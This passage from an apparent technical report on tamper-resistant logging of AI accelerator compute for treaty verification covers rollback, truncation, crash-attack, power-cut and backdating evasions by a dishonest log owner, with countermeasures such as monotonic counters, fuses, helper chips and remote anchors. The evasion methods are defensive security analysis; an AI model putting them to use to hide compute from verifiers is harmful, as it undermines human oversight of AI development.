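If the owner restores a copy of the logger's state from 14:00 and deletes the 50 entries made since then, the remaining log still has valid signatures, an unbroken hash chain and no missing sequence numbers. The chip appears to have been off for 50 minutes, and the log no longer records 2.4 × 10^18 operations. Restoring the old copy also brings back erased signing keys and makes used signature indexes available again.

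The authentication tag doesn't help because the state was genuine at 14:00. *TEE Is Not a Healer* (Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman, 2025) explains that a sealed state shows who wrote it but not whether a newer one exists. A running processor can keep a hash of its stored data in working memory and notice if someone swaps the data, but a restart clears that memory. *Rollbaccine* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) points out that a program recovering from a rollback attack cannot distinguish it from an ordinary crash.

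### Binding the state to a counter

To recognise the 14:00 copy as old, the processor needs only one reliable number. A monotonic counter supplies it, because its value can go up but never down. Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2025), in *It's a Feature, Not a Bug*, describe the usual method, which for a logging processor would work like this:

1. Hash all parts of the state into one short digest.
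2. Combine the digest with the monotonic counter's new value and sign the result.
3. Store the state and the signature anywhere, including on the owner's disk.
4. After a restart, check the signature and compare the number in the stored state with the counter.

If the counter was at 9,000 at 14:00 and 9,050 at 14:50, the processor rejects the 14:00 copy of the state at 14:50 because the copy still contains 9,000. The owner can't lower the counter, and changing the number in the copy would invalidate the signature. The order in which the processor advances the counter and saves the state matters if the power fails between the two steps.

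Trusted Firmware, an open-source project for Arm processors, lists the properties such a counter needs. Only trusted code may advance it, and nothing may lower it. At its maximum it must stop instead of wrapping around to zero. It must also keep its value for the life of the device, even when the power is off.

The counter has to advance often, because all states saved between two steps have the same counter value. If it advanced once a day, the owner could copy the state just after midnight, run the chip all day and restore the copy before the next midnight. The owner could do this every day, and the log would show a chip that was almost always off. If the counter advances every minute, each restoration can hide at most a minute of work.

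### Why an accelerator has no easy place for the counter

Many small security chips have flash memory on the same piece of silicon as the processor, and Trusted Firmware considers such memory the ideal place for a monotonic counter. But flash cells need higher voltages and extra manufacturing steps, and factories rarely offer them on processes finer than about 28 nanometres, while leading accelerators use much finer ones. PSA Certified's *Implementing the 10 Security Goals*, a guide for makers of connected devices, also warns that on-chip flash is not always available for large integrated chips.

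The first versions of Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which run a program in a protected area called an enclave, included trusted counters. According to Burke and colleagues, the newer server technologies Intel TDX and AMD SEV, which protect whole virtual machines, have none. The designer of a logging processor therefore has to use fuses, add a component, or rely on another machine to store the count.

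### Fuses

Advanced chips have fuses, and a burned fuse can't be restored. A fuse counter burns one more fuse at each step, and its value is the number of burned fuses. It can't use ordinary binary, because going from 7 (0111) to 8 (1000) would mean restoring three burned fuses.

A fuse-based counter needs many fuses because each step uses one up. According to Trusted Firmware, a 10-bit counter takes 1,024 bits of fuses. Advancing the counter once a day for ten years would take about 3,650 fuses, and advancing it once a minute over the same period would take 5.3 million.

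CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification*, written for the Caliptra security block, recommends storing each bit in three fuses and treating the bit as burned if any of the three reads as burned, because a fuse is more likely to fail by staying unburned than by burning on its own. The daily counter would then need nearly 11,000 fuses. A power cut during a burn can't lower the count, and the chip retries the burn at the next start.

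Existing fuse counters are much smaller because they track firmware versions, which change only occasionally. Microchip's *13.6.2 Anti-Rollback Counter* describes a counter with 255 fuses. At one step a minute, it would run out in just over four hours.

### Replay-protected flash

A separate flash chip can store the counter if it rejects old messages that the owner resends. A replay-protected memory block (RPMB) is a small area of a storage device that accepts only authenticated writes. The manufacturer gives the storage device and the logging processor a shared key. The processor sends each write with a MAC that covers the data and the device's write count, so the owner can't record a genuine write and repeat it later. When the processor reads the data back, it sends a nonce, and the device's reply must authenticate that nonce.

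A replay-protected monotonic counter (RPMC) uses a similar exchange, but the flash chip stores only a few counters instead of blocks of data. PSA Certified considers both suitable for devices that must resist physical attacks if the link between the chips is authenticated, since an attacker can reach the wires. The verifier must also trust the flash manufacturer. Fukami and Buurke (*Keyless Entry*, 2024) overwrote RPMB data on two storage chips without the key, using electromagnetic fault injection to defeat the chips' MAC check.

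Flash also wears out. In *ROTE*, Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) tested SGX's counters, which Intel stored in the same flash chip as the computer's start-up firmware. An increment took 80 to 250 milliseconds and a read took 60 to 140. After 1.05 million writes, the memory was unusable. One increment a minute would wear it out in two years, and one every 250 milliseconds would do so in three days. Removing the main board's battery or reinstalling Intel's software deleted all the counters.

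Intel limits how often programs can increment some of its counters to prevent this kind of wear. Intel's *Monotonic Counters*, a guide for programs that run in a protected part of the chipset, says each program can make 100 increments before it must wait for a restart or 24 hours. A log that advanced the counter every minute would reach that limit in 100 minutes.

### One changed bit per update

Wear depends partly on how the counter represents its value. In ordinary binary, the lowest bit changes at every step, and going from 7 to 8 changes four bits. Ariadne, a 2016 design by Raoul Strackx and Frank Piessens, changes only one bit per update. This is the minimum, because an update that changed no bits would leave no record in memory.

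A Gray code orders binary numbers so that neighbours differ in only one bit. With three bits, the sequence is 000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100. The last bit still changes at every other step, but a balanced Gray code spreads the changes almost evenly across the bits. A 20-bit counter has about a million values, so each bit would change about 52,000 times over a full count, compared with about a million times for the last bit in ordinary binary.

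A Gray code counter with 20 rewritable bits would last about two years at one step a minute, and each extra bit would double that. A fuse counter also changes one bit per step, but it can use each bit only once. The Gray code counter needs memory that can rewrite single bits in both directions, which rules out ordinary flash.

### Batteries and TPMs

A processor can update a battery-powered register any number of times without wearing it out. But the owner can remove the battery, and even an honest owner's battery will eventually fail. Removing the battery resets Intel's counters to zero on computers that have a coin battery and keep the counter in ordinary boot flash. After a reset, the counter will eventually reach its old values again, and old copies of the state will then match it.

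The battery-backed key described earlier for erasing old keys from flash avoids this problem. The processor replaces that key whenever its state changes, so it can no longer decrypt old copies of that state. If the battery fails, the current copy becomes unreadable too. With a monotonic counter and a fixed sealing key, an owner who later extracted the key could still read the old copies.

Servers with a TPM can already store monotonic counters in it. *Chimera* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that updating a hardware-backed counter takes about 97 milliseconds and reading it takes about 35, which is fast enough for a log with one entry a minute. The logging processor would have to authenticate its exchanges with one particular TPM, or the owner could substitute another. The TPM's memory also wears out, and eight accelerators in one server would probably share its TPM.

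### Neighbouring chips

ROTE avoids slow, wearing memory by having other machines remember the number. Matetic and colleagues designed it for SGX enclaves, but logging processors could work the same way. When chip 417's count rises to 9,050, the update has four steps:

1. Its processor signs the new number and sends it to a group of helpers.
2. Each helper stores the number in working memory and replies.
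3. Chip 417's processor returns the replies, and each helper checks its own reply and confirms.
4. When enough helpers have confirmed, the processor seals its state with 9,050.

After a restart, chip 417 retrieves the latest number the helpers hold and rejects any state with a lower number. A helper that restarts recovers its own table of numbers from the other helpers.

The group needs n = f + 2u + 1 helpers, where f is the number that may be dishonest and u is the number that may be unreachable. With one dishonest helper and two unreachable ones, the group needs six helpers. Chip 417 waits for four confirmations when it updates its number and four answers when it restarts. Any two sets of four out of six have at least two members in common. Only one of those can be dishonest, so at least one honest helper will report the latest number. A dishonest helper can't invent a higher number because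 chip 417 signs each number.

On a local network, updates took 1 to 2 milliseconds. If every chip in the example fleet updated six helpers once a minute, the group traffic would be about 4,000 messages a second across the data centre.

### When the owner runs every helper

Matetic and colleagues state that an attacker can violate the guarantee only by resetting every participating machine to its initial state. The guarantee is strong when the machines belong to different organisations, but a log owner who keeps them all in one building can switch them all off. If every helper loses its working memory and the owner starts a new group, no helper has a record that chip 417 had reached 9,050.

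The owner could also break the guarantee without a mass restart by extracting the keys of more than f helpers and using them to report old numbers. The verifier can make both attacks harder by choosing helpers at random from different buildings, changing them regularly and investigating simultaneous restarts. But if the owner controls every helper's power and storage, the helpers can't replace memory outside the owner's control.

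Some helpers could instead belong to the verifier or a treaty partner. ROTE's updates took hundreds of milliseconds or more when the machines were far apart, which is still fast enough for an entry every minute. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (Brandenburger, Cachin and colleagues, 2017) describes a related approach in which a service's clients together keep track of its history. For a usage log, the clients would be the verifiers and witnesses.

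### A remote verifier

The verifier's anchors already provide some protection. If the previous log head in chip 417's start entry is older than the latest anchor, the verifier knows that somebody has restored an old state. If the latest anchor is from 14:00, the verifier can detect a return to the 13:30 state but not to the 14:05 state.

The processor can also check whether its own log state is current. At each start, it sends the verifier a nonce, and the verifier signs a reply containing the nonce and the latest head it holds. The processor then refuses any state older than that head. If the processor had to wait for this reply before starting, a fault at the verifier could keep an honest owner's fleet switched off. The processor could instead start without a reply, mark its entries as unconfirmed, and give the verifier a deadline for checking them.

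*CVM-Store* (2026), a storage system for confidential virtual machines, offers a similar choice. It groups operations into periods called epochs and registers each one with a trusted outside party. A crash can lose at most one epoch if the system pauses new changes until the trusted party confirms the last epoch, or two if it continues without waiting. With hourly anchors, a chip that keeps working while an anchor is in transit could therefore lose almost two hours of entries.

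The table compares the options for one update a minute. The speeds for fuses, flash, batteries and a remote verifier are typical engineering values.

| Option | Write limit | Time per update | What the verifier must trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuses | One fuse per step, 5.3 million in ten years | Under a millisecond | The chip | Chip area |
| RPMB or RPMC | Flash wear | Milliseconds | The flash chip and its shared key | A small part on the board |
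| Battery-backed register | None in practice | Microseconds | The chip, and a safe response to battery loss | Battery replacement |
| TPM | Memory wear | About a tenth of a second | The TPM and its link to the processor | Low if the server has one |
| Neighbouring chips | None | 1 to 2 milliseconds | That the owner can't reset or corrupt the whole group | Network traffic |
| Remote verifier | None | Tens to hundreds of milliseconds | The verifier's records and availability | A service that is always online |

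### Detecting a rollback and recovering from one

A monotonic counter can show that a state is old, but it can't recover the current one. Chu and colleagues call a system rollback-detecting if it never runs on old data, and rollback-resistant if it can also recover as though the attack had not happened. If a system can only detect rollbacks, a rollback still causes a loss of service, because the system stops when it has no current data.

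Rollbaccine is a rollback-resistant system that sits between the file system and the disk and copies every write to backup machines. If a program needs a write to survive a crash, Rollbaccine waits for the backups before confirming it. It copies other writes in the background to save time. After a rollback, it restores the disk from a backup. The overhead was at most 19% in most tests, but a simulated mail server, which constantly forces its data to disk, lost 71% of its throughput.

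Detecting an old log state would be enough to stop a dishonest owner from using it, but an honest owner who loses the latest state also needs a way to recover. If chip 417's counter is at 9,050 and a disk failure leaves only the copy saved at 9,000, the processor will not continue. Without a recovery procedure, anyone able to damage the stored state could put the chip out of service.

Rollbaccine copies everything, but a logging processor shouldn't export its signing key. Instead, it can send its helpers only the latest signed entry and log head, which take up less than 200 bytes. To recover, the processor generates a new signing key, uses its identity key to prove that the new key belongs to chip 417, and continues the log from the saved entry. The rest of the owner's log can come from ordinary backups, since checking them against the log head reveals any changes.

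The processor has to be careful about whose copy it accepts, because the helpers may have been rolled back themselves. Keshavarzi and colleagues show that asking a group of replicas and taking the newest answer is unsafe, and they found errors in some earlier recovery schemes. Five replicas are enough if up to two may fail and none can roll back, but the system needs six if one of the two failures may be a rollback and other replicas may restart.

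### The storage that existing designs provide

NVIDIA's accelerator boards already have some permanent memory, called the InfoROM. When a GPU replaces a faulty row of its memory with a spare, it records the change there. NVIDIA's *User Visible Statistics* lists separate codes for successful and failed attempts to write these records, and administrators can read the number of records.

The InfoROM shows that an accelerator can save its own records in the field. However, Nvidia describes it as storage for maintenance data and specifies no replay protection or write limit. A logging processor could keep sealed state there, but would still need another way to check whether that state was current.

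Caliptra relies on the surrounding chip to supply fuses. CHIPS Alliance requires each of Caliptra's internal version counters to support at least 64 steps and expects designers to use them sparingly. Only fixed start-up code can burn these fuses, and only when a signed firmware image specifies it, so ordinary firmware couldn't use them to count log entries. Caliptra's measurement registers lose their contents without power, and Caliptra relies on an outside device such as a TPM to seal secrets.

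A chip's firmware version counters matter to a usage log because an owner who restored old firmware might bring back a flaw that allows false readings to be signed. The chip's fuses store the oldest version it will accept, which can be older than the version it is running. A chip on version 10 could still accept versions 7 to 9, so an honest owner can undo a faulty update. The log should record each firmware rollback, but its own state should never return to an earlier one.

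OpenTitan is an open-source design for a security chip. Its first production chip, Earl Grey, has a megabyte of embedded flash and 16,384 bits that can each be written only once. Even if all of those bits were available, a counter that advanced once a minute would use them up in 11 days, so a log would need to keep its counter in flash.

The second generation, still in development, replaces both kinds of memory with two megabytes of resistive RAM, which stores bits as differences in electrical resistance. OpenTitan made the change so that manufacturers can use more recent processes. The new chip only emulates one-time memory. The bits are physically rewritable, but the controller prevents software from rewriting them. Both generations are chips separate from the accelerator. An accelerator maker could put one on the board today, but would have to protect the link between the chip and the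 operation counters.

### A layered design for chip 417

The following design, based on general principles, combines four of these options so that the owner has to defeat several kinds of memory at once to return the log to an earlier state.

- **Battery-backed key:** every minute, the logging processor seals its state with a new random key and overwrites the previous key. The sealed state can go on the owner's disk.
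- **Helpers:** six logging processors in other racks store chip 417's latest signed entry and log head. They include this data in their own sealed state, so it survives an ordinary power cut.
- **Verifier:** an outside party receives an anchor every hour and must approve any recovery that the helpers can't complete.
- **Fuses:** the processor burns one of 64 fuses whenever it has lost its battery-backed key and has to recover. It includes the number of burned fuses in its next start entry.

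Suppose the owner wants to hide the work that chip 417 did between 14:05 and 14:50.

| What the owner does at 14:50 | What happens | Work that could be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Restores the 14:05 state | The processor can't decrypt it | None |
| Also removes chip 417's battery | The helpers supply the latest entry, and a fuse records the recovery | Up to a minute |
| Also erases the helpers' memory and batteries | The verifier allows recovery only from the 14:00 anchor or later | Up to 50 minutes |
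| Extracts chip 417's secrets instead | The owner can sign false entries, but can't change the 14:00 anchor | Everything since the anchor, and all later work |

In the third case, the verifier can assume that chip 417 ran at full speed for the 50 missing minutes. That adds 5,950 units to the chip's total instead of the 2,400 it did at its usual pace, so the owner is worse off than if they had kept the log. An honest owner whose battery fails loses at most a minute, as long as enough helpers are still working.

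The fuses limit how often the owner can try. If the verifier did not count the gaps and the owner hid a full hour at peak speed on all 10,000 chips, each attempt would hide 7.1 × 10^22 operations. Using all 64 fuses on every chip would hide 4.6 × 10^24, less than half the European threshold. After the last fuse, a processor that loses its key again should not start, and the owner would have to replace the chip under the verifier's supervision.

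## Telling a power cut from a deleted ending

Suppose chip 417 has just restarted, and the last entry in its log is from 14:35. The power may have failed at 14:35, or the owner may have run the chip until 14:50, deleted the last 15 entries and then cut the power.

Truncation, which means removing the newest entries, leaves a log that still passes every check on its links. In the toy hash chain, the entries 48, 51, 96 and 47 gave the heads 14, 485, 176 and 518. Without its last entry, the log ends at 176, as an intact log would have a minute earlier.

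Accidents can shorten a log in the same way. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested a service that approves or refuses actions by AI agents and adds each decision to a hash chain. In one configuration, the database confirmed each write before saving it to disk. Shaw crashed the database in five runs and lost seven decisions that the service had already announced, but every chain still passed verification.

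### One tag in place of many

Di Ma and Gene Tsudik proposed replacing the separate tags on entries with a single aggregate tag for the whole log. As van der Veeken describes it, the device does three things for each new entry:

1. It computes a MAC of the entry with the current key.
2. It hashes the old aggregate tag together with this MAC to get the new aggregate tag.
3. It erases the old aggregate tag, the MAC and the key.

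In the example below, the MACs are made-up numbers, and the toy hash function combines them, starting from 0.

| Entry | Work (units) | MAC | Aggregate tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 205 | 205 |
| 2 | 51 | 618 | 991 |
| 3 | 96 | 77 | 888 |
| 4 | 47 | 340 | 949 |

After the fourth entry, the device holds only the value 949. If the owner deletes that entry, the verifier computes 888 from the other three, which doesn't match 949. The owner would need 888 to hide the deletion. With a real hash function, nobody can compute 888 from 949, and the keys needed to recompute it no longer exist.

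This protection fails if old tags remain readable. An owner who copied the tag 888 before the device erased it can put it back. The protection also fails if the separate MACs are kept, because anyone can combine 205, 618 and 77 to get 888.

Verifiers may still want separate MACs to find the entry at fault. Van der Veeken describes a variant that keeps them but starts the aggregate with the MAC of a dummy entry, which the device never stores. The other MACs are then not enough to compute an earlier aggregate. According to *Accountability of Things* (2023), checking entries individually takes two extra MACs per entry, or about 34 MB a year for chip 417 with 32-byte MACs.

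The dummy entry doesn't help against an owner who copies the aggregate tag itself every minute. Encrypting the tags, as the Linux logger NITRO does, stops the owner from computing with them but not from restoring an old copy. The current tag must therefore stay in the logging processor's protected memory.

The same applies to chip 417's signatures. The owner can read every old signature on the disk, so a log cut off after any signed entry still ends with a valid signature. While the processor is running, the verifier can expose the cut by sending a nonce and asking for a signature on the latest log head. This is harder when the processor has restarted and the owner says the processor lost its latest state.

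### When a crash is the excuse

An accidental power failure can destroy both recent entries and the key or tag that would show they existed. To replace a key, a device writes the new one and deletes the old one. Avizheh and colleagues point out that an operating system may reorder these steps, so a crash between them can leave neither key.

If a verifier accepts a power cut as the explanation for missing final entries, the owner can hide a deletion with a crash attack, in which they delete entries, erase the keys and crash the machine so that the loss looks like an accident. But a verifier who never accepts that explanation will accuse honest owners after real power cuts.

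Avizheh and colleagues study an adversary much like a log owner. It can choose what the device logs and read the log file after every new entry. Until it breaks in, it can't read the small protected memory that holds the keys. After the break-in, it can change everything and crash the device. It wins if it removes or alters entries from before the break-in without the verifier noticing.

They show that some protected memory is necessary, because an accident and an attack can leave identical evidence if the verifier can't trust any key information after a crash. The alternative is reliable storage outside the device, which they set out to avoid.

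Protected memory isn't enough. In earlier schemes, a genuine crash could wipe the key, so the verifier had to accept a missing key, and an attacker could make a deletion look like a crash by erasing it. SLiC, the one earlier scheme designed to resist crash attacks, encrypts the entries and shuffles their positions in the file. This hides which entries are newest from someone who sees the file once, but an attacker who has watched the file grow can restore an earlier version of all of it.

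### Two keys that change at different rates

Avizheh and colleagues use two keys. The fast key changes with every entry. The slow key changes at random times set by a secret calculation, with a probability of 1/m at each entry. Because the slow key rarely changes, a genuine crash rarely destroys it, so the verifier can require it to be present.

Suppose the slow key changes to its third version at entry 55 and its fourth at entry 80. The log reaches entry 90, and an attacker cuts it back to 60. The verifier can calculate from the starting keys that a device with 60 entries should hold the third version, but the device holds the fourth. The attacker can't compute the third version from the fourth, and the verifier rejects the log if the slow key is missing.

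The choice of m is a compromise. Let c be the number of entries that an ordinary crash can destroy, and suppose the attacker deletes a further ℓ entries. Avizheh and colleagues bound the chance of success for an attacker who leaves the slow key in place:

P = (1 − 1/m)^ℓ × 1/(⌊c/m⌋ + 1)

The brackets around c/m mean rounding down. If c is 30 and the attacker deletes 30 more entries, the chance is 18% when m is 30 but only 0.02% when m is 5. But a slow key that changes more often is more likely to be lost by accident. If a crash during a key change destroys the key one time in ten, an honest crash loses the slow key 0.3% of the time when m is 30 and 2% when m is 5. Avizheh and colleagues suggest adding more slow keys instead of relying on one compromise value.

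They measured the cost by logging 1,048,576 events of 160 characters each.

| Scheme | Windows PC | Raspberry Pi |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 2 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Two keys | 40 seconds | 324 seconds |
| SLiC | 95 seconds | 789 seconds |

Even the Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer, protected about 3,200 events a second, far more than chip 417's one a minute. But Avizheh and colleagues set both m and c to about 16,000 in this test, and by their formula an attacker could then delete another 16,000 entries with an 18% chance of success.

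### The expendable set

After a crash, the verifier has to identify the expendable set, the entries that an accident could have affected. The size of this set depends on the cache, the temporary memory that holds entries before they reach permanent storage.

Suppose the cache holds 30 entries and the log ends at entry 1,000. The crash may have damaged entries 971 to 1,000, which the device was still writing, destroyed entries 1,001 to 1,030 before any reached the disk, or affected some from each group. It can have affected at most 30 entries, but the verifier doesn't know which, so up to 60 are unreliable, or an hour of the log at one entry a minute.

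At its usual pace, chip 417 does 2,880 units of work in an hour. If the owner's whole fleet lost power once a day, the entries in doubt would cover 1.05 × 10^25 operations a year, slightly more than the European threshold. A smaller cache reduces the problem. If the logging processor finishes saving each entry before starting the next, the expendable set is two entries.

A log should report an entry as "saved" only if the entry would survive a power cut. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) shows that a system that confirms an entry before writing it permanently can't guarantee that the entry will survive a crash. It describes signed receipts that record whether the entry was durable when the system issued the receipt. When Shaw's database waited for the disk before confirming, the same kind of crash lost nothing in five runs. A receipt for a write to the owner's disk still depends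 on that disk working as documented, and it doesn't prevent the owner from deleting the entry later.

Extra storage can repair some of the damage. In *Forward Integrity and Crash Recovery for Secure Logs*, Blass and Noubir (2019) mix each entry into about five cells of a table, so that the remaining cells can restore lost entries. The table is 12% larger than the plain log and can restore up to about the square root of the number of entries in the log. For a year of chip 417's readings, the table takes an extra 9 MB and can restore 725 entries, or 12 hours of readings. It can restore only entries that the device had already added to it, not those still in the cache.

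### Saving the state or advancing the counter first

A logging processor that uses a monotonic counter to detect rollback must update both its saved state and the counter each minute, and the power can fail between the two updates. Suppose both are at 9,050 and the processor is moving to 9,051.

| | State first | Counter first |
|---|---|---|
| After a cut between the steps | Newest state 9,051, counter 9,050 | Newest state 9,050, counter 9,051 |
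| Honest explanation | Power failed before the counter advanced | Power failed before the processor saved the state |
| Dishonest explanation | The owner is collecting different versions of state 9,051 | The owner deleted state 9,051 |
| State that matches the counter | 9,050, if the processor kept it | None |

If the counter advances before the log entry is saved, a power cut between the two steps leaves the log one entry behind the counter. Deleting the latest entry has the same result, so the processor can't tell which happened. Brandenburger and colleagues describe this problem for trusted programs in general. A strict processor won't start in this state, so an honest owner needs outside help after such a power cut. A lenient one accepts a log that is one entry behind, which lets the owner discard the latest entry at every restart.

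Saving the new state before updating the counter avoids the deadlock. In Ariadne, Strackx and Piessens's design, which changes one bit per counter update, the processor accepts only a state whose number equals the counter. *Recalling a Witness* (2017), which gives a computer-checked proof of Ariadne's safety, notes that a crash during the update may or may not have advanced the counter. The old and new states are both on disk, so one of them matches in either case.

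The owner could exploit this order by cutting the power repeatedly. Each cut could leave another version of state 9,051, and the owner could later choose the most convenient one. Ariadne prevents this by advancing the counter twice during recovery, as Burke and colleagues explain. The counter goes from 9,050 to 9,052, so no leftover version of state 9,051 will ever match it.

The processor should release the signed entry last, after the counter has advanced. If it released entry 9,051 before advancing the counter and the power failed, it would resume from 9,050 and sign a different entry 9,051. An honest owner would then appear to have forked the log. With one-time signature keys, repeating the index would also reuse a key, which would make forgery possible.

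### Cutting the power at 59 seconds

Careful ordering protects only what the processor has tried to save. Suppose the processor copies its work counter to permanent memory every 60 seconds, and the owner cuts the power 59 seconds after the last copy. Chip 417 has done about 47 units of work in that time, but after the restart its counter shows the last saved value.

If each restart takes 61 seconds, the owner can repeat this 720 times a day. The chip performs 34,000 units of work a day and records none of it. The whole fleet would pass the European threshold in about 29 days with its counters unchanged. Training would be possible but slow, because restarts take up half the time and the developer has to save the model before every cut.

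Saving more often reduces the loss but requires more writes. *CVM-Store* lets a program set the interval between updates to its outside counter, from 1 to 281 milliseconds. Even at 281 milliseconds, a badly timed cut would hide less than a quarter of a unit, but each chip would need 112 million updates a year.

It is better to record work before the chip does it. In a design based here on general principles, the processor reserves an allowance in permanent memory and lets the accelerator run only within it:

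1. At 14:00 the counter reads 812,400. The processor saves a ceiling of 812,520, which is 120 units higher and covers about a minute at full speed.
2. The accelerator starts work.
3. When it has used half the allowance, the processor saves a new ceiling, 120 units above the current reading.
4. At a planned shutdown, the processor replaces the ceiling with the exact reading.
5. After a crash, it counts from the ceiling.

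If the power fails after 59 seconds, the true reading is about 812,447 and the processor resumes from 812,520. The logged total is then 73 units too high, and this error cannot exceed one allowance. An owner who cut the power 720 times a day would now record 86,400 units for 34,000 units of work.

The processor must be able to stop the accelerator when it can't save a new ceiling. Otherwise the owner could block the save, run the accelerator past the old ceiling, and hide the excess with a crash.

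A larger allowance means fewer writes but a bigger error after a crash. The number of writes is calculated for a chip running at its usual pace.

| Allowance | Time at full speed | Writes per chip a year | Most the fleet's log can overstate after one power cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 units | 6 seconds | 4.2 million | 1.2 × 10^20 operations |
| 120 units | 1 minute | 420,000 | 1.2 × 10^21 operations |
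| 7,200 units | 1 hour | 7,000 | 7.2 × 10^22 operations |

The largest allowance would overstate an honest owner's usage by up to 0.7% of the European threshold each time the fleet lost power. The start entry should therefore include both the last signed reading and the ceiling, so the verifier knows the true figure lies between them. The processor can record the difference as a separate adjustment, which keeps the jobs in an itemised log consistent with the counter.

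Shaw's service allows the same kind of error. It records each decision before announcing it, so a fault can leave a record of a decision that nobody received. In 70 runs with 155,946 requests, Shaw found no announced decision without a record, but for 287 recorded decisions the client got no answer. An entry in the log therefore shows that a decision was made but doesn't prove that the action took place. Likewise, the amount of reserved work is an upper limit on what the chip did.

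### Counting restarts

Reserving work removes the gain from repeated power cuts, but the verifier should still know how often they happen. The boot number in each start entry shows whether a whole session is missing. The processor can add a count of sessions that ended without a planned shutdown. It has to save both numbers before the accelerator starts work, or a quick power cut could leave them unchanged.

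A high count of unexpected power losses gives the verifier a reason to investigate, though it doesn't prove cheating. If chips in the fleet lose power unexpectedly once every 100 days on average, or about 0.3 times a month, a chip that does so twenty times in a month would need an explanation. The verifier can also compare chips in the same server, because a power failure there should stop all eight accelerators at about the same time.

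Restart records can also reduce wear on the monotonic counter. *Scalable Byzantine Consensus via Hardware-assisted Secret Sharing* (2016) describes a design that keeps a fast counter in temporary memory and saves it only before a planned restart, together with the next value of a slow hardware counter. After an unplanned restart, the saved value and the hardware counter don't match, so the trusted program stops. The paper warns that a dishonest operator could force a restart and then reset the count through the procedure for rejoining the system. A logging processor's recovery procedure must therefore never return the work counter to zero.

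### Power for one last write

A small energy store can turn most accidental power cuts into orderly shutdowns. When the supply voltage starts to fall, the processor stops the accelerator, reads the work counter and saves the value. It can sign that value after the restart.

A 10-millifarad capacitor discharging from 5 volts to 3 supplies 80 millijoules, enough to run a half-watt processor for 160 milliseconds. Saving a few hundred bytes to flash usually takes much less time. The accelerator needs hundreds of watts, so the capacitor should power only the logging processor and its memory.

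The owner can remove or short-circuit the capacitor, so the processor should test it at every start, record the result, and still reserve work in advance. An honest owner then usually loses nothing in a power cut, while one who disables the capacitor loses the unused allowance and leaves a record of the fault.

### HardLog's separate device

The server can also write the log to a device it cannot erase. In *HARDLOG*, Ahmad, Lee and Peinado built one for Linux computers from a $60 circuit board and a $60 solid-state drive, connected by USB. The device adds entries only at the end of its log. To delete old entries, an administrator has to send a command over an authenticated connection that ends inside the device.

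With HardLog, the computer waits until the device has received every pending entry before starting a new program or changing a user's permissions. Less critical events, such as reading a file, continue at once. Their entries reach the device within 15 milliseconds when the computer's buffer is 1 MB, and within 83 milliseconds when it is 10 MB. Across a range of ordinary programs, HardLog slowed the computer by 6.3% on average.

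The device first holds new entries in temporary memory, so it also needs backup power. Ahmad and colleagues estimate that one second of it is enough and that a capacitor could supply it. If the computer crashes, the entries already on the device survive, which avoids the false tamper alarms that other systems raise after a crash.

Fitting one device to every eight-chip server in the example fleet would cost about $150,000 in total at the prototype's price. Eight chips produce roughly 590 MB of minute-by-minute readings a year, so storage would not be a constraint. The logging processors should still sign the entries, and should hold back each new job until the device has confirmed the entry describing it.

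HardLog assumes that the computer is honest until an intruder takes it over, and it does not cover physical attacks. The owner of a compute log, however, can open, replace or unplug the device. The verifier would therefore have to supply the device in a sealed enclosure and hold the only key that authorises deletion. The owner could still destroy the device, but could no longer present a shortened log as its complete contents.

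## Proving when an entry was made

A complete log can still contain false times. Each of chip 417's entries includes a time from the logging processor's own clock, and the log owner may be able to disturb that clock or steal the key that signs its readings.

A verifier may need to know the order of two entries, the time between them or the calendar date of each, and each of these requires different evidence. The hash chain establishes order, because an entry that contains the hash of another must have been made after it. Elapsed time requires a clock that runs at a known rate. A calendar date requires evidence from outside the machine, because a sealed chip works the same way whatever the date.

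The work counter gives a rough check on elapsed time. Chip 417 can do at most 119 units of work a minute, so 2,880 units take at least 24 minutes. If the chip's clock advanced by only ten minutes during that work, the clock is slow.

### Backdating and postdating

Backdating an entry means giving it a date earlier than the true one. Suppose a treaty limit on training takes effect on 1 July. Chip 417 is used for training on 5 July, but its owner dates the entry 28 June to make it appear that the limit did not apply.

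Postdating gives an entry a date later than the true one. Suppose a developer uses up its yearly allowance of computation by 20 December. It could then date the next ten days' work 3 January, so that the work counts towards the new year's allowance.

In both cases the running total is correct, but the work appears in the wrong period. A verifier who checks only the total will miss the false date.

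### An earliest and a latest possible time

Two pieces of outside evidence can date an entry without relying on the chip's clock. An unpredictable public value inside the entry shows that the processor made the entry after that value appeared, and an anchor shows that it did so before the anchor reached its recipient.

Suppose a public source publishes a random number at 12:00, and the logging processor includes it in chip 417's next entry. At 12:05 the verifier receives an anchor that covers this entry. The entry must therefore have been made between 12:00 and 12:05, so its timestamp of 12:03 can be wrong by at most three minutes.

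| Evidence | What the verifier knows | What a dishonest owner could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Random number and anchor | Made between 12:00 and 12:05 | Shifted the time within those five minutes |
| Random number only | Made after 12:00 | Made the entry a month later and backdated it |
| Anchor only | Made before 12:05 | Made the entry a week earlier and postdated it |
| Neither | Nothing about the date | Chosen any date |

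Because the entries form a chain, one random number sets the earliest possible time for every later entry, and one anchor sets the latest possible time for every earlier entry. The processor therefore doesn't need a new random number each minute.

The random number reaches the processor through the owner's network, so the owner can supply an old one. A number from 11:00 would still be valid evidence that the entry was made after 11:00, but the range of possible times would grow from five minutes to 65. The verifier should set a maximum age for these numbers and treat older ones as a fault.

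### Inventing a whole log afterwards

If nobody outside the owner's control ever received an anchor, whoever holds the signing key can invent the entire log later. In December, for example, the key holder could fabricate a year of readings for chip 417, going back to January. Each entry could contain the correct random number for its supposed date, because public randomness sources archive old values. The sequence numbers, hash chain and signatures would all pass verification.

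An operator could write a whole year's log in December. A computer that makes 10,000 signatures a second could sign 525,600 entries, one for each minute of the year, in 53 seconds. Anchoring the finished log then would prove only that it existed in December.

If the verifier registered the public key in January, forward security prevents someone who steals the current signing key in December from forging entries for earlier months. However, someone who copied the original seed in January can still forge entries for the whole year.

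### Linked timestamps

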